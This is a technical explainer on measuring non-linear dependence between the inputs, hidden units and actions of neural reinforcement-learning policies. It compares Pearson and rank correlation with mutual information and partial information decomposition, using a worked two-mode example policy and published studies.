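# Measuring non-linear dependence between the inputs and outputs of neural policies

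## Neural policies, recorded behaviour, and what it means for an action to depend on an input

A neural policy is a neural network that chooses what an agent does. Its input is what the agent observes, such as the angles of a robot's joints or the pixels of a game screen, and its output is an action or a set of probabilities over actions. Engineers usually train these networks by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward for good behaviour. It is hard to tell from a trained network's thousands or millions of weights which observations matter to which actions, so researchers often measure statistical dependence. They run the policy, record its inputs, internal activity and outputs, and calculate how closely these are related. The most familiar measure, the Pearson correlation coefficient, describes how well a straight line fits the relation, and it can be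 zero for an input that affects the action at every step. Mutual information and several other measures detect a relation of any shape between two variables, but they are harder to estimate. Even these measures can be zero when applied to one input at a time, if that input's effect on the action depends on another input.

### Agents, policies and returns

OpenAI's *Part 1*, a primer on reinforcement learning, describes an agent acting in an environment. At each time step, the agent receives an observation and takes an action, and the environment changes, partly in response. The agent also receives a reward, which is a single number. The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole run, often with later rewards given less weight, and training aims to maximize the expected return.

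The primer distinguishes the state, a complete description of the world at one moment, from the observation, which may leave things out. A robot might sense its joint angles but not the weight in its gripper. Papers often use "state" for both. The difference matters here because a network can respond only to information in the current observation or in a memory of earlier ones.

A policy is a rule that maps observations to actions. A deterministic policy always gives the same action for the same input, while a stochastic policy assigns probabilities to actions and the agent samples from them. Actions may be discrete, like the moves in a board game, or continuous, like the torque of a motor. For discrete actions, a stochastic network typically computes a score for each action and converts the scores into probabilities. For continuous actions, it typically computes an average action, to which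 the agent adds random noise. Anyone analysing a stochastic policy has to choose between studying the action taken and studying the probabilities or average action behind it, because only the action taken contains noise that the inputs don't explain.

### From neurons to a two-mode policy

The units of these networks are simple. As *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) sets out, each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a non-linear function. Neurons stand in layers, and the layers between input and output are the hidden layers. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) puts the whole computation in two lines, with h₀ as the input, W for a layer's weights and b for its biases:

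hᵢ = relu(Wᵢ hᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ) for each hidden layer

output = Wₖ hₖ₋₁ + bₖ for the last layer

The function relu(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. In that work the output has one entry per action, and the policy takes the action with the largest entry.

Real policy networks are too big to follow by eye. The example in OpenAI's primer has two hidden layers of 64 units, which with two inputs and one output already comes to 4,417 weights and biases. A much smaller case will do for comparing measures of dependence. Take a policy with two inputs, a sensor reading x and a mode s, and one continuous action u:

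u = s · x

The sensor reads −3, −1, 1 or 3 with equal probability. The mode is −1 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the sensor reads. In mode 1 the action copies the sensor, and in mode −1 it reverses the sign. Two hidden units are enough to build this two-mode policy as a network:

h₁ = relu(x + 3s)

h₂ = relu(−x − 3s)

u = h₁ + h₂ − 3

There are eight possible cases, each with probability 1/8.

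| Mode s | Sensor x | Hidden unit h₁ | Hidden unit h₂ | Action u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| −1 | −3 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| −1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | −3 |

Controllers roughly like the two-mode policy exist. Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, considers a pendulum with a motor at its pivot that is too weak to lift it straight to the top. Without friction, the pendulum's energy changes at a rate equal to the torque times the angular velocity, so torque adds energy when it acts in the direction of the swing and removes energy when it acts against it. Tedrake's controller is u = −k · (angular velocity) · (energy error), where k is a positive constant and the energy error is the present energy minus the energy needed to reach the top. If x is the angular velocity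 and s is 1 when the pendulum has too little energy and −1 when it has too much, the two-mode policy is this controller with only the sign of the energy error kept. Åström, Aracil and Gordillo, in *A family of smooth controllers for swinging up a pendulum* (2008), also use a velocity term that adds energy in one region of the state space and removes it in another, but without a switch.

### Rollouts and the questions put to them

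The analyst works from rollouts, which are recorded runs of the policy in its environment. Here, each time step is one row containing the observation, the activation of every hidden unit, and the action. A rollout of the two-mode policy would be a long list of rows drawn from the table above.

Such a list can be used to study how the action depends on an observed variable. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) gives the example of how an agent's x-coordinate influences the probability that it moves in a certain direction. An answer averaged over many steps describes the policy as a whole. This is one of three targets of explanation in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which classifies more than 250 papers. The other two are a single decision and a particular stretch of behaviour.

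An analyst can use the same rows to study how the action depends on a hidden unit. Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020), in *How Do You Act?*, did this for an agent trained on three classic control tasks: swinging up a pendulum, swinging up a pole on a moving cart, and balancing such a pole. The agent's policy network had hidden layers of 400 and 300 units. They recorded every unit at every step of an episode and calculated the Pearson correlation between each unit's activation and the action. On the two cart tasks, good performance went with mostly weak correlations. They concluded that units contribute as members of larger groups and not individually. That may be right, but Pearson correlation alone cannot distinguish this explanation from strong non-linear dependence on individual units, which can also produce weak correlations.

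### Independence

To ask about dependence of any shape, one needs a definition that makes no mention of lines. Two variables X and Y are independent if, for every pair of values,

P(X = a and Y = b) = P(X = a) · P(Y = b)

and they are dependent if this fails for even one pair. In other words, learning the value of X leaves every probability for Y where it was. The left side is the joint distribution and the right side is the product of the marginals, the distributions of each variable taken alone. Mutual information, as *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it, is an average of the logarithm of the ratio between these two sides.

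Across the eight cases, u = 1 has probability 1/4. When the sensor reads 3, u can only be 3 or −3, so the probability of u = 1 drops to zero. By the definition, the action therefore depends on the sensor. It also depends on h₁, because u is certain to be 1 when h₁ is 4.

In both mode 1 and mode −1, the action is −3, −1, 1 or 3 with probability 1/4 each, so learning the mode s does not change the probabilities of the action u. By the definition, action and mode are therefore independent, even though the mode decides the sign of every action. The effect of s shows only when s and x are considered together, and the two together determine u completely.

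### Dependence in a record and the effect of a change

The case of the mode shows that "the action depends on s" can mean two things. It can mean that the probabilities of u in the recorded rows differ with s, or that changing s in an experiment, with everything else held fixed, changes u. For the two-mode policy, the first is false, but the second is true in all eight cases because flipping s flips the sign of u, and u is never zero.

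The opposite mismatch is just as easy to build. If the network has a third input that duplicates the sensor reading x, and all the weights on that input are zero, the action in the record depends on the duplicate exactly as much as on x, even though changing the duplicate has no effect on the action.

Both mismatches occur in trained agents. Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested transfer entropy, a measure of how much one agent's past helps to predict another's next action. They paired agents from separate runs, which could not have influenced each other. When they included the early part of training, the test detected influence in 100.00% of such pairs in one game and 99.95% in another. This happened because the agents shared a drift. Each took fewer random actions as training went on, so one agent's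 behaviour carried information about how far training had progressed, and hence about the other's behaviour. In synthetic coin-flip sequences with no agents, removing the drift alone reduced the false-alarm rate from 100% to its normal level.

*Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Norton, 2026) reports a unit that affected an agent's score even though its activation showed hardly any visible dependence on the agent's actions. The agent played the video game Pong at expert level with only three active units in a layer of 64. Norton calculated a Fisher ratio for each of the three, which compares how much a unit's average activation differs between actions with how much its activation varies within each action. Two units scored 0.724 and 0.801, while the third scored 0.014, so its average activation was nearly the same for every action.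 Yet switching off the third unit cut the agent's score from +19.4 to +7.4.

Norton explains this by saying that the unit serves the network's other output, a prediction of future return that shares its hidden units with the policy. The unit correlates with that prediction. But a trained agent of this type picks its moves from the policy output alone, so the lost points must have come through the policy. The unit may act like the mode s, changing how the other two units affect the action while showing little relation to the action by itself. A Fisher ratio cannot test this because it compares averages for one unit at a time, so a value near zero does not show that the action is independent of the unit. The result also comes from a single network.

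A drawback of interventions, or experiments that change the input, is that they may produce an observation the agent would never encounter.

### The policy selects its own data

In most statistical work the process under study does not choose which inputs enter the sample. A policy does, because each action affects what the agent observes next. The probability of a rollout makes this explicit. Writing z for the state of the world (the usual letter, s, is taken by the mode), a for the action and π for the policy, it is

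P(z₀) · π(a₀ | z₀) · P(z₁ | z₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | z₁) · P(z₂ | z₁, a₁) · …

The policy affects which states are visited at every step. Its visitation distribution gives, for each state, the average number of time steps per episode spent in that state, divided by the average length of an episode. In *Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Huang (2020) proved that every task with episodes of bounded length has a unique steady-state distribution under any given policy, and that the distribution of the agent's inputs converges to it in essentially all such learning processes. An analyst who collects enough episodes from a fixed policy is therefore sampling from a specific distribution, which changes if the policy, the starting states or the environment changes.

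A record of Tedrake's pendulum can omit one of the policy's two modes entirely. Under his controller, and without friction, the energy error changes at the rate −k · (angular velocity)² · (energy error), so it shrinks towards zero and never changes sign. A pendulum that starts with too little energy will therefore never have too much, and the controller will never push against the swing. Suppose an analyst recorded the two-mode policy only on swing-ups of this kind, each ending when the pendulum reaches the target energy. Every row would have s = 1 and u = x, and a straight line would fit the record perfectly. Because s is constant, it would be statistically independent of u, and the record would contain no evidence that the action depends on s.

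The eight cases describe the network, but treating them as equally likely assumes that the pendulum visits each one equally often. This assumption fits a record in which the pendulum starts above the target energy as often as below it, with velocities spread evenly in both modes. A real pendulum's record would be less even, and its velocity and mode would probably be related. Any number computed from the table therefore depends on both the policy and this distribution.

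Papadopoulos and Psannis calculated the mutual information between observation and action for three types of agent, and concluded that for a learned policy a value from one run characterises that run and not the learning algorithm. The environment can also change the recorded behaviour even when the weights stay fixed. Norton took agents trained on the game Breakout and tested them in a version that repeated the previous action a quarter of the time. One agent's score fell from 350.6 to 25.6, but the number of active hidden units changed by at most four in any of the three agents tested. A statistic of the network's activity can therefore stay steady while the behaviour it is meant to explain deteriorates sharply.

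## What linear correlation measures, and which dependencies it misses

The Pearson correlation coefficient of two variables X and Y is

r = E[(X − E[X]) · (Y − E[Y])] / (σ_X · σ_Y)

where E[·] is the average over the recorded rows and σ is the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. The numerator is the covariance. A row adds to it when X and Y lie on the same side of their averages and subtracts from it when they lie on opposite sides. Dividing by the standard deviations removes the units of measurement and keeps r between −1 and 1. Tjøstheim, Otneim and Støve (2018), in *Statistical dependence*, trace the idea to Francis Galton, who needed a measure of association for his studies of heredity in the 1880s, and the precise mathematics to Karl Pearson in 1896.

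The straight line that predicts the action u from an input x with the smallest mean squared error has slope r · σ_u / σ_x. Its predictions therefore have variance r² · σ_u², so r² is the share of the action's variance that the line accounts for. When the correlation is 0.5, the line accounts for only a quarter of the variance, and when the correlation is 0, the line is flat.

X and Y can have a curved relationship even when the best-fitting line is flat and their correlation is 0. An important exception, which Tjøstheim and colleagues point out, is when X and Y are jointly normal, meaning that their joint distribution is a two-dimensional bell shape. In that case, a correlation of 0 does imply independence. The actions of trained agents are often far from normally distributed, so this exception may not apply to them.

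### Responses that never change direction

Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, trained agents that could choose any force within a range on simulated control tasks. The agents tended to choose the two ends of the range, which engineers call bang-bang control. Xu and Tran (2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, saw the same behaviour on real equipment. The output of their first network for swinging up a pole on a cart jumped across nearly the full range between −10 and 10 volts in less than 0.05 seconds, and broke the cart's wheel within two seconds of starting.

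A switch is about as far from a straight line as a response can get, yet Pearson correlation handles it fairly well. Take u = sign(x), with x spread uniformly between −1 and 1. The covariance is the average of |x|, which is 1/2. The standard deviation of x is 1/√3 and that of u is 1, so

r = (1/2) / (1/√3) ≈ 0.87

and the line accounts for 75% of the variance. The reason is that the response is monotone: as x grows, u never falls. *Adjust Pearson's r to Measure Arbitrary Monotone Dependence* (2022) makes the general argument that r does register monotone relations of any shape and merely understates the non-linear ones.

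Linear correlation can still greatly understate a dependence. Suppose the switch moves away from the centre, so that u is 1 for the highest fraction p of sensor readings and 0 for the rest. The same calculation gives r = √3 · √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.87 again for p = 1/2 but 0.17 for p = 0.01. An emergency brake that engages on the top 1% of readings depends only on the sensor, yet a straight line would explain only 3% of its variance. An analyst who ranked inputs by r could easily drop that sensor from the list.

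### Responses that cancel out

Correlation is 0 when the rows that add to the covariance balance the rows that subtract from it, even if the output depends on the input. The textbook case is a symmetric response such as u = x², which might describe an agent that brakes harder the further it drifts from the centre in either direction. If the values of x are symmetric around 0, the covariance is the average of x³, which is 0. Tjøstheim and colleagues simulated 500 points of this kind, with added noise, and got a sample correlation of −0.001.

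That zero correlation depends on the positions the agent visits as well as on its response. If the agent only drifts to the right, so that x is uniform between 0 and 1, the correlation between x and x² is 0.97. *Different coefficients for studying dependence* (2021) also found that Pearson correlation can detect a response that rises and then falls, as long as the response is not symmetric.

Correlation can also miss an oscillating response, because the rises and falls largely cancel. Beneddine (2022), in *Nonlinear input feature reduction for data-based physical modeling*, built a test function f = (q + 3) · cos(2πq), where q is a ratio calculated from two inputs. The value of q determines f exactly, but their correlation was 0.04. Beneddine was concerned that anyone screening inputs by correlation would discard q, the one variable that makes the function easy to learn.

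In the two-mode policy, u = s · x, the cancellation happens between modes. Both x and u average 0, so their covariance is the average of the product x · u = s · x². The four rows in mode 1 contribute 9, 1, 1 and 9, and the four rows in mode −1 contribute −9, −1, −1 and −9. These sum to 0, so the correlation is 0. But the correlation is 1 within mode 1 and −1 within mode −1.

If a share p of the rows come from mode 1, and the sensor readings are distributed as before in each mode, then r = 2p − 1. For the same network, r is 0.8 in a rollout that spends 90% of its time in mode 1 and 0 in a rollout split evenly between the modes, so an analyst would find a strong linear relation in the first and none in the second.

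Engineers have designed controllers with this kind of reversal for decades. Åström and Furuta (1996), in *Swinging up a Pendulum by Energy Control*, move the pivot of a pendulum with the acceleration

u = sat(k · (E − E₀)) · sign(θ̇ · cos θ)

Here θ is the angle from upright, θ̇ is the angular velocity, E is the energy, E₀ is the target energy and k is a constant. The function sat caps the result at the largest acceleration the motor allows. The response to velocity changes sign when the energy passes its target, as in Tedrake's controller from the previous section. It also changes sign when the pendulum passes the horizontal, because cos θ does. So if the pendulum is still below its target energy when it rises past the horizontal, the response takes both signs within a single swing-up. The correlation between velocity and action then depends partly on how long the pendulum spends above and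 below the horizontal.

### Interactions

The effect of the mode s is harder to detect than that of the sensor x. The covariance of s with the action is the average of s² · x, which equals the average of x since s² = 1. That average is 0 regardless of how much of the record falls in each mode. Splitting the record by the sign of x would reveal the effect, but the analyst would have to know to split it that way.

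A linear model misses the dependence even when it uses both inputs. Fitting u ≈ a + b·x + c·s to the balanced record gives b = 0 and c = 0, because the two inputs are uncorrelated with the action and with each other. The fit therefore explains none of the variance in the action, even though x and s determine it completely.

Tjøstheim and colleagues give a more general family of such cases. Let X = U · W and Y = V · W, where U, V and W are independent. The covariance of X and Y is E[U] · E[V] · Var(W), so it is 0 whenever U or V has mean 0, even though X and Y share the factor W. The two-mode policy is the member of this family with U = 1, V = s and W = x.

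*Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* (Yang, Walker and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem in the brain, using a model neuron that responds to the orientation of an edge in an image. Swapping black and white reverses the neuron's response. If both versions of each edge are equally common, the average response is the same for every orientation. But the spread of the responses still changes with orientation, so squaring them recovers the information about orientation.

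Squaring also works on the sensor of the two-mode policy. Since u² = x² in every row, the squares of the sensor and the action have a correlation of 1. Tjøstheim and colleagues mention this kind of remedy for financial data, where today's price change may be uncorrelated with yesterday's although the sizes of the two are related. But squaring reveals nothing about the mode, because s² is always 1. The analyst could detect the mode by adding a column for the product s · x, whose correlation with the action is 1, but would need to know the policy already to choose that product.

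### Rank correlation

Two alternatives to Pearson's coefficient use only the order of the values. Spearman's coefficient replaces each value with its rank in the record and calculates the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Kendall's coefficient compares every pair of rows. A pair is concordant if the row with the larger x also has the larger u, and discordant if it has the smaller u. The coefficient is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the total number of pairs.

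Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients equal 1 for any response that always rises, even a non-linear one. For u = x³, with x uniform between −1 and 1, both are 1, while Pearson correlation is 0.92. Because they use ranks, they are also less affected by a few extreme values, such as those from a sensor fault in a rollout. Tjøstheim and colleagues drew 500 points from a distribution with a true correlation of −0.5 and then added three outliers. The Pearson estimate moved from −0.53 to −0.36, while Spearman's moved only from −0.52 to −0.49 and Kendall's from −0.37 to −0.35.

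Neither coefficient detects a response whose rising and falling parts cancel out, because both still measure whether large values of one variable go with large values of the other. *On a copula product characterizing independence and perfect functional dependence* (2026) notes that if X is normally distributed around 0 and Y = X², the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall coefficients are all exactly 0.

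The two-mode policy gives the same result. Of the 28 pairs formed by its eight rows, 10 are concordant for sensor and action, 10 are discordant and 8 are tied, so Kendall's coefficient is 0. Spearman's is also 0. The four possible values of x are evenly spaced and equally common, as are those of u, so converting them to ranks only rescales them and leaves the correlation unchanged.

A correlation far from 0 can also mislead, because the relationship may not be linear. *A Mutual Information Approach to Calculating Nonlinearity* (2015) cites Anscombe's quartet, four small data sets with the same Pearson correlation. One follows a noisy line, one follows a smooth curve, and outliers distort the other two. Scatter plots make these differences obvious, but inspecting one for each of several hundred hidden units is impractical.

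### Correlations between single units and the action

In the study introduced in the previous section, Meyes and colleagues calculated a correlation for every hidden unit. They trained each agent for 800,000 time steps with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm for continuous actions in which a second network learns to estimate the return and guides the policy. They then ablated parts of the policy network by holding the activations of chosen units at zero. They ablated between 5% and 90% of a layer at a time, moving the block of ablated units along the layer in steps of ten, and recalculated the correlations after each ablation.

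On the task of swinging up a pole on a cart, silencing 20 units (5% of the first layer) usually did little harm, but silencing either units 100 to 119 or units 270 to 289 made the agent fail. Silencing units 100 to 119 also raised the mean and variance of the correlations among the remaining units. Meyes and colleagues took this as support for their hypothesis that a robust policy does not rely on units tied closely to one direction of movement.

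The other block, units 270 to 289, fits the hypothesis less well. In one passage the paper reports a general increase in correlation after both ablations, but in another it places the ablation of this block among those with a small mean and variance. Meyes and colleagues then extended the hypothesis so that unusually low values could also signal failure, which makes it much harder to refute. The third task, swinging up a pendulum without a cart, showed the opposite pattern from the start, with higher means and variances accompanying higher returns. Weak correlations are therefore not a general sign of a working policy. The paper shows the coefficients only in figures, so it is hard to say how weak they were on the cart tasks.

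Meyes and colleagues also plotted the activity of a whole layer at each of the 1,000 time steps in an episode. They used UMAP, an algorithm designed to keep close neighbours together when it arranges high-dimensional points on a plane. While the agent balanced the pole, the layer's activity alternated between two separate paths, one for each direction of the cart. The paths merged when the cart and pole were almost still. They found this surprising because single units had shown only weak correlations, and they based their conclusion about groups of units on it.

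The correlations may be weak because each coefficient covers a whole episode. An episode on this task includes a swing-up, a short period of stabilizing and a long period of balancing, and a unit could rise with the action in one phase and fall with it in another. These opposite trends would cancel, as in the two-mode policy. Seyde and colleagues saw trained agents split a similar task into two phases, using full force to swing up the pole and almost none to keep it there. Xu and Tran trained a separate network for each phase and joined them with a switch.

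Calculating the correlations separately for each phase would be an easy check. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2025) does something similar, but correlates units with each other rather than with the action. It groups the states a policy can reach, for example into critical and non-critical ones, and builds a separate correlation network for each group. This can expose a sign reversal, but only if the groups happen to match the policy's modes.

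### How a linear code produces weak correlations

Weak correlations with single units can also arise when nothing non-linear is going on. Suppose the output is a plain weighted sum of N hidden units:

z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_N h_N + b

Lakshminarasimhan, Pouget and colleagues (2018), in *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations*, worked out how strongly one neuron should correlate with an output of this kind, in order to study how monkeys judge the direction in which they are moving. For unit k the correlation is

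r_k = [w₁ · Cov(h_k, h₁) + … + w_N · Cov(h_k, h_N)] / (σ_k · σ_z)

If the N units in a layer are uncorrelated and have equal variances and equal positive weights, each unit's correlation with the output reduces to 1/√N. In a layer of 400 units, each unit would have a correlation of 0.05 with the output and explain 0.25% of the output's variance, although all 400 together would explain 100% of it.

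The formula also shows why correlation and ablation can disagree. The sum includes a unit's covariances with all the other units, so a unit with zero weight can still correlate with the output if it varies with units that have nonzero weight. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues wanted to explain such a case in monkeys. Neurons in one brain area predicted the monkeys' choices substantially better than neurons in a second area. However, inactivating the second area impaired performance, and inactivating the first did not.

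The output layer of a policy network computes a weighted sum of the units in the last hidden layer. Many networks then pass this sum through a squashing function that keeps the action within its limits. Before the squashing, the output is exactly linear in the units, even if each unit correlates only weakly with it. Weak correlations in the 300-unit second layer of the agents that Meyes and colleagues studied therefore cannot show that the layer's code for the action is non-linear.

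In the first layer, however, both explanations remain possible, because its 400 units affect the action only through another layer of non-linear units. The two blocks whose removal caused failure are in this first layer. Meyes and colleagues did not measure the mutual information between units and actions, or fit a linear model to all the units at once. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) fitted such linear models to agents with memory, using ridge regression, a form of linear regression that discourages large weights. The models predicted the agent's past and future positions, and overlapping groups of units contributed to both predictions. Applying the same method to actions would show how much of the first layer's code is linear.

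In the two-mode policy, hidden units h₁ and h₂ each have a correlation of 0.51 with the action, so each explains 26% of its variance on its own. Since the action is u = h₁ + h₂ − 3, a linear model with both units explains 100%. This is more than the two separate shares added together because the units are negatively correlated, at −0.47.

Fitting a curve instead of a line to a single unit would hardly help. The best possible prediction of the action from h₁ alone, linear or not, explains 32% of the variance. Most of what a line through h₁ misses is information that only h₂ carries. Whether the policy's code counts as linear depends on the layer, however. The same policy is entirely non-linear in its inputs, where the best linear model explains none of the variance in the action.

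### Three units that explain little alone

Norton made a similar comparison in a trained Pong agent with three units, relating each unit to the agent's value estimate (its prediction of future return).

| Active unit | Correlation with the value estimate | Variance explained by a line |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.513 | 26.4% |
| 47 | 0.277 | 7.7% |
| 54 | 0.516 | 26.7% |
| All three, non-linear fit | – | 99.3% |

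Norton obtained the joint figure in the last row by fitting a small neural network, but the three single figures come from straight lines, so the row doesn't prove that a linear code is spread over the three units. The separate shares add up to about 61%, which is what a joint linear model would explain if the units were uncorrelated. If they are correlated, a linear model could explain less than that or considerably more, as it does for the hidden units of the two-mode policy. Norton does not report a joint linear fit, so we can't tell how much of the increase to 99.3% comes from combining the units and how much from allowing curves and interactions.

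Some non-linearity is likely, since these units sit in the first of two fully connected layers and their signals pass through another 64 non-linear units before reaching the value output. A joint figure close to 100% is also unsurprising, because the other 61 units in the layer are almost silent. The agent therefore has to compute its value estimate from these three, and a sufficiently flexible model should be able to reproduce that computation. Still, the comparison shows that single-unit correlations can badly understate how much information a small group of units carries. Norton gives a joint figure only for the value estimate, not for the agent's actions.

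## Mutual information for one input and for several

Mutual information is the average amount by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. It does not assume that the relationship between them is linear. The measure comes from the theory of communication that Claude Shannon published in 1948.

### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy is the usual measure of uncertainty. If a variable Y takes the value b with probability p(b), its entropy is

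H(Y) = Σ p(b) · log₂(1/p(b))

where Σ means a sum over all the values. With logarithms to base 2 the result is in bits, and with natural logarithms it is in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a variable that never changes has an entropy of 0. Timme and Lapish (2018), in *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience*, suggest thinking of entropy as the average number of yes/no questions it takes to find the value. The action of the two-mode policy, u = s · x, is −3, −1, 1 or 3 with probability 1/4 each, so its entropy is 2 bits. Two questions are enough: whether the action is positive, and whether its size is 3.

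Conditional entropy, H(Y|X), is the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. It is the average of the entropy of Y at each value of X, weighted by how often that value occurs. When the sensor x reads 3, the action u is 3 or −3 with equal probability, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The other three readings also leave 1 bit each, so H(u|x) = 1.

Mutual information is the difference between the two entropies:

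I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

The mutual information between the sensor and the action is 2 − 1 = 1 bit, although their correlation is 0. The sensor gives the size of the action but not its sign.

The four actions are equally likely in either mode s, so H(u|s) = 2 and I(s;u) = 0. An analyst who replaced correlation with mutual information but still tested one input at a time would detect that the action depends on the sensor but miss that it also depends on the mode.

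### Why zero means independence

The mode's zero is not a defect of the measure. Mutual information is 0 exactly when two variables are independent, and the first section showed that the mode and the action are. To see why the rule holds, write p(a, b) for the probability that X = a and Y = b together. The difference of entropies then becomes

I(X;Y) = Σ p(a, b) · log₂[p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b))]

If X and Y are independent, every ratio in the sum is 1, every logarithm is 0, and so is the total. The converse rests on the fact that ln t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, with equality only at t = 1. Set t = p(a) · p(b) / p(a, b) and sum over the pairs that actually occur:

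−I(X;Y) · ln 2 = Σ p(a, b) · ln t ≤ Σ p(a, b) · (t − 1) = Σ p(a) · p(b) − 1 ≤ 0

Mutual information therefore can't be negative. If it is 0, both inequalities must be equalities. Equality in the first means that t = 1, and so p(a, b) = p(a) · p(b), for every pair that occurs. Equality in the second means that the products p(a) · p(b) for those pairs add up to 1, so the product must be 0 for every pair that never occurs. Since p(a, b) is also 0 for those pairs, p(a, b) = p(a) · p(b) for every pair, which is the definition of independence.

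Timme and Lapish compared correlation and mutual information on three simulated data sets, one with a linear relation and two with non-linear ones. The correlation was statistically significant only for the linear relation, while the mutual information was significant for all three. Independent variables have a mutual information of 0 when it is calculated from their exact probabilities, but an estimate from a finite rollout will rarely be exactly 0.

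### Conditioning on another input

Conditional mutual information measures what X adds about Y when a third variable Z is already known:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X,Z)

Once the sensor reading is known, 1 bit of uncertainty about the action remains, and knowing the mode removes it. So I(s;u|x) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit, which reveals that the action depends on the mode.

| Quantity | Value in bits |
|---|---|
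| Sensor and action, I(x;u) | 1 |
| Mode and action, I(s;u) | 0 |
| Sensor and action, given the mode, I(x;u\|s) | 2 |
| Mode and action, given the sensor, I(s;u\|x) | 1 |
| Both inputs together and action, I(x,s;u) | 2 |

The chain rule connects these values:

I(x,s;u) = I(x;u) + I(s;u|x) = 1 + 1

I(x,s;u) = I(s;u) + I(x;u|s) = 0 + 2

Both orders give the same total but divide it differently. The mode gets half the credit if it comes second and none if it comes first. The chain rule gives no reason to prefer either order.

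Conditioning can also hide an input. Timme and Lapish imagine three magic coins that always land the same way. Any two share 1 bit of information, but they share 0 bits given the third, because the third already shows how both landed. The same happens with the duplicate sensor from the first section, which the network ignores. Given x, the copy adds no information about the action, as it should, but given the copy, x adds none either. An analyst who dropped every input with zero conditional mutual information would drop both, including the one the network uses.

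Conditioning on a third variable can also make independent variables dependent. Timme and Lapish give the example of two independent fair coins and a third that shows heads exactly when at least one of the first two does. Given the third coin, the first two share 0.19 bits. Selecting rows by action, such as studying only the moments when an agent braked, can have the same effect on inputs. In the full record of the two-mode policy, sensor and mode are independent. Among the rows with u = 3, the sensor reads 3 in mode 1 and −3 in mode −1, so each determines the other, and I(x;s|u) = 1 bit.

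### Redundancy and synergy

The magic coins and the two-mode policy are opposite extremes. Duplicate sensors are redundant because each provides the same information, while the sensor and the mode are synergistic because together they provide information that neither provides alone. Most pairs of inputs probably fall somewhere in between.

In *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, Williams and Beer (2010) proposed a method for separating the two effects that is now known as partial information decomposition. It splits the information that two sources X₁ and X₂ give about a target Y into four parts: one redundant, one unique to X₁, one unique to X₂, and one synergistic.

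I(X₁;Y) = redundant + unique₁

I(X₂;Y) = redundant + unique₂

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = redundant + unique₁ + unique₂ + synergistic

These are three equations with four unknowns, so the mutual informations alone do not determine the parts. Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third gives the co-information, which equals redundancy minus synergy. A co-information of 0 can therefore mean that there is no redundancy or synergy, or equal amounts of both.

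The two-mode policy is an easy case. The mode alone gives 0 bits about the action, so if no part is negative, the redundant part and the part unique to the mode must both be 0. That leaves 1 bit unique to the sensor (the size of the action) and 1 bit of synergy (the sign).

Each of the policy's two hidden units has 0.80 bits of mutual information with the action, and together they have 2 bits. Synergy therefore exceeds redundancy by 0.40 bits, but these values don't determine the redundancy itself, which could be anything from 0 to 0.80 bits.

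Williams and Beer resolve this by defining a measure of redundancy. For each value of the target, they calculate how much information each source provides about that value, take the smaller amount, and average over the target's values. The two hidden units provide equal amounts for every action (0.68 bits about −3 and 0.84 bits about each of the others), so this measure counts all 0.80 bits as redundant. But the two units never identify the action in the same row. Unit h₁ identifies it in three of the rows in mode 1, and h₂ identifies it in three of the rows in mode −1.

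*The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) reports at least 18 other measures. One of them counts only information that an observer could compute exactly from either source alone. By this measure the redundancy is 0, because the hidden units share no such information: h₁ = 0 is compatible with every value of h₂, and h₂ = 0 is compatible with every value of h₁.

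| Measure of redundancy | Redundant | Unique to each unit | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and Beer | 0.80 | 0 | 1.20 |
| Exactly shared information only | 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The dispute began with an even simpler case, in which an agent has two independent on/off sensors and four actions, one for each combination of readings. Each sensor gives 1 bit about every action, so Williams and Beer's measure finds 1 bit of redundancy between the sensors. Harder and colleagues, in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012), objected that the measure compares how much information each sensor gives, not whether it is the same information. They wanted the redundancy in such a case to equal the mutual information between the sensors, which is 0 here.

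Liardi and colleagues set out a serious objection to this intuition. If we rename the four actions A, B, C and D, the probabilities don't show that an action is a pair of sensor readings. For someone who only wants to know whether the action was A, either reading rules out the same amount of probability. So if a statistical measure should not depend on labels, the argument goes, it should not reflect the intuition about two separate sensors.

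*Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) proves that, with three or more sources, no measure can meet three attractive requirements at once: that no part is negative, that relabelling changes nothing, and that independent sources have no redundancy in the copying case. Liardi and colleagues advise choosing a measure by what the analysis is for, asking, for instance, whether independent sources should ever count as redundant and whether negative parts would make sense. For policies it seems wiser to report the mutual informations and the co-information first, since these don't depend on the choice of measure.

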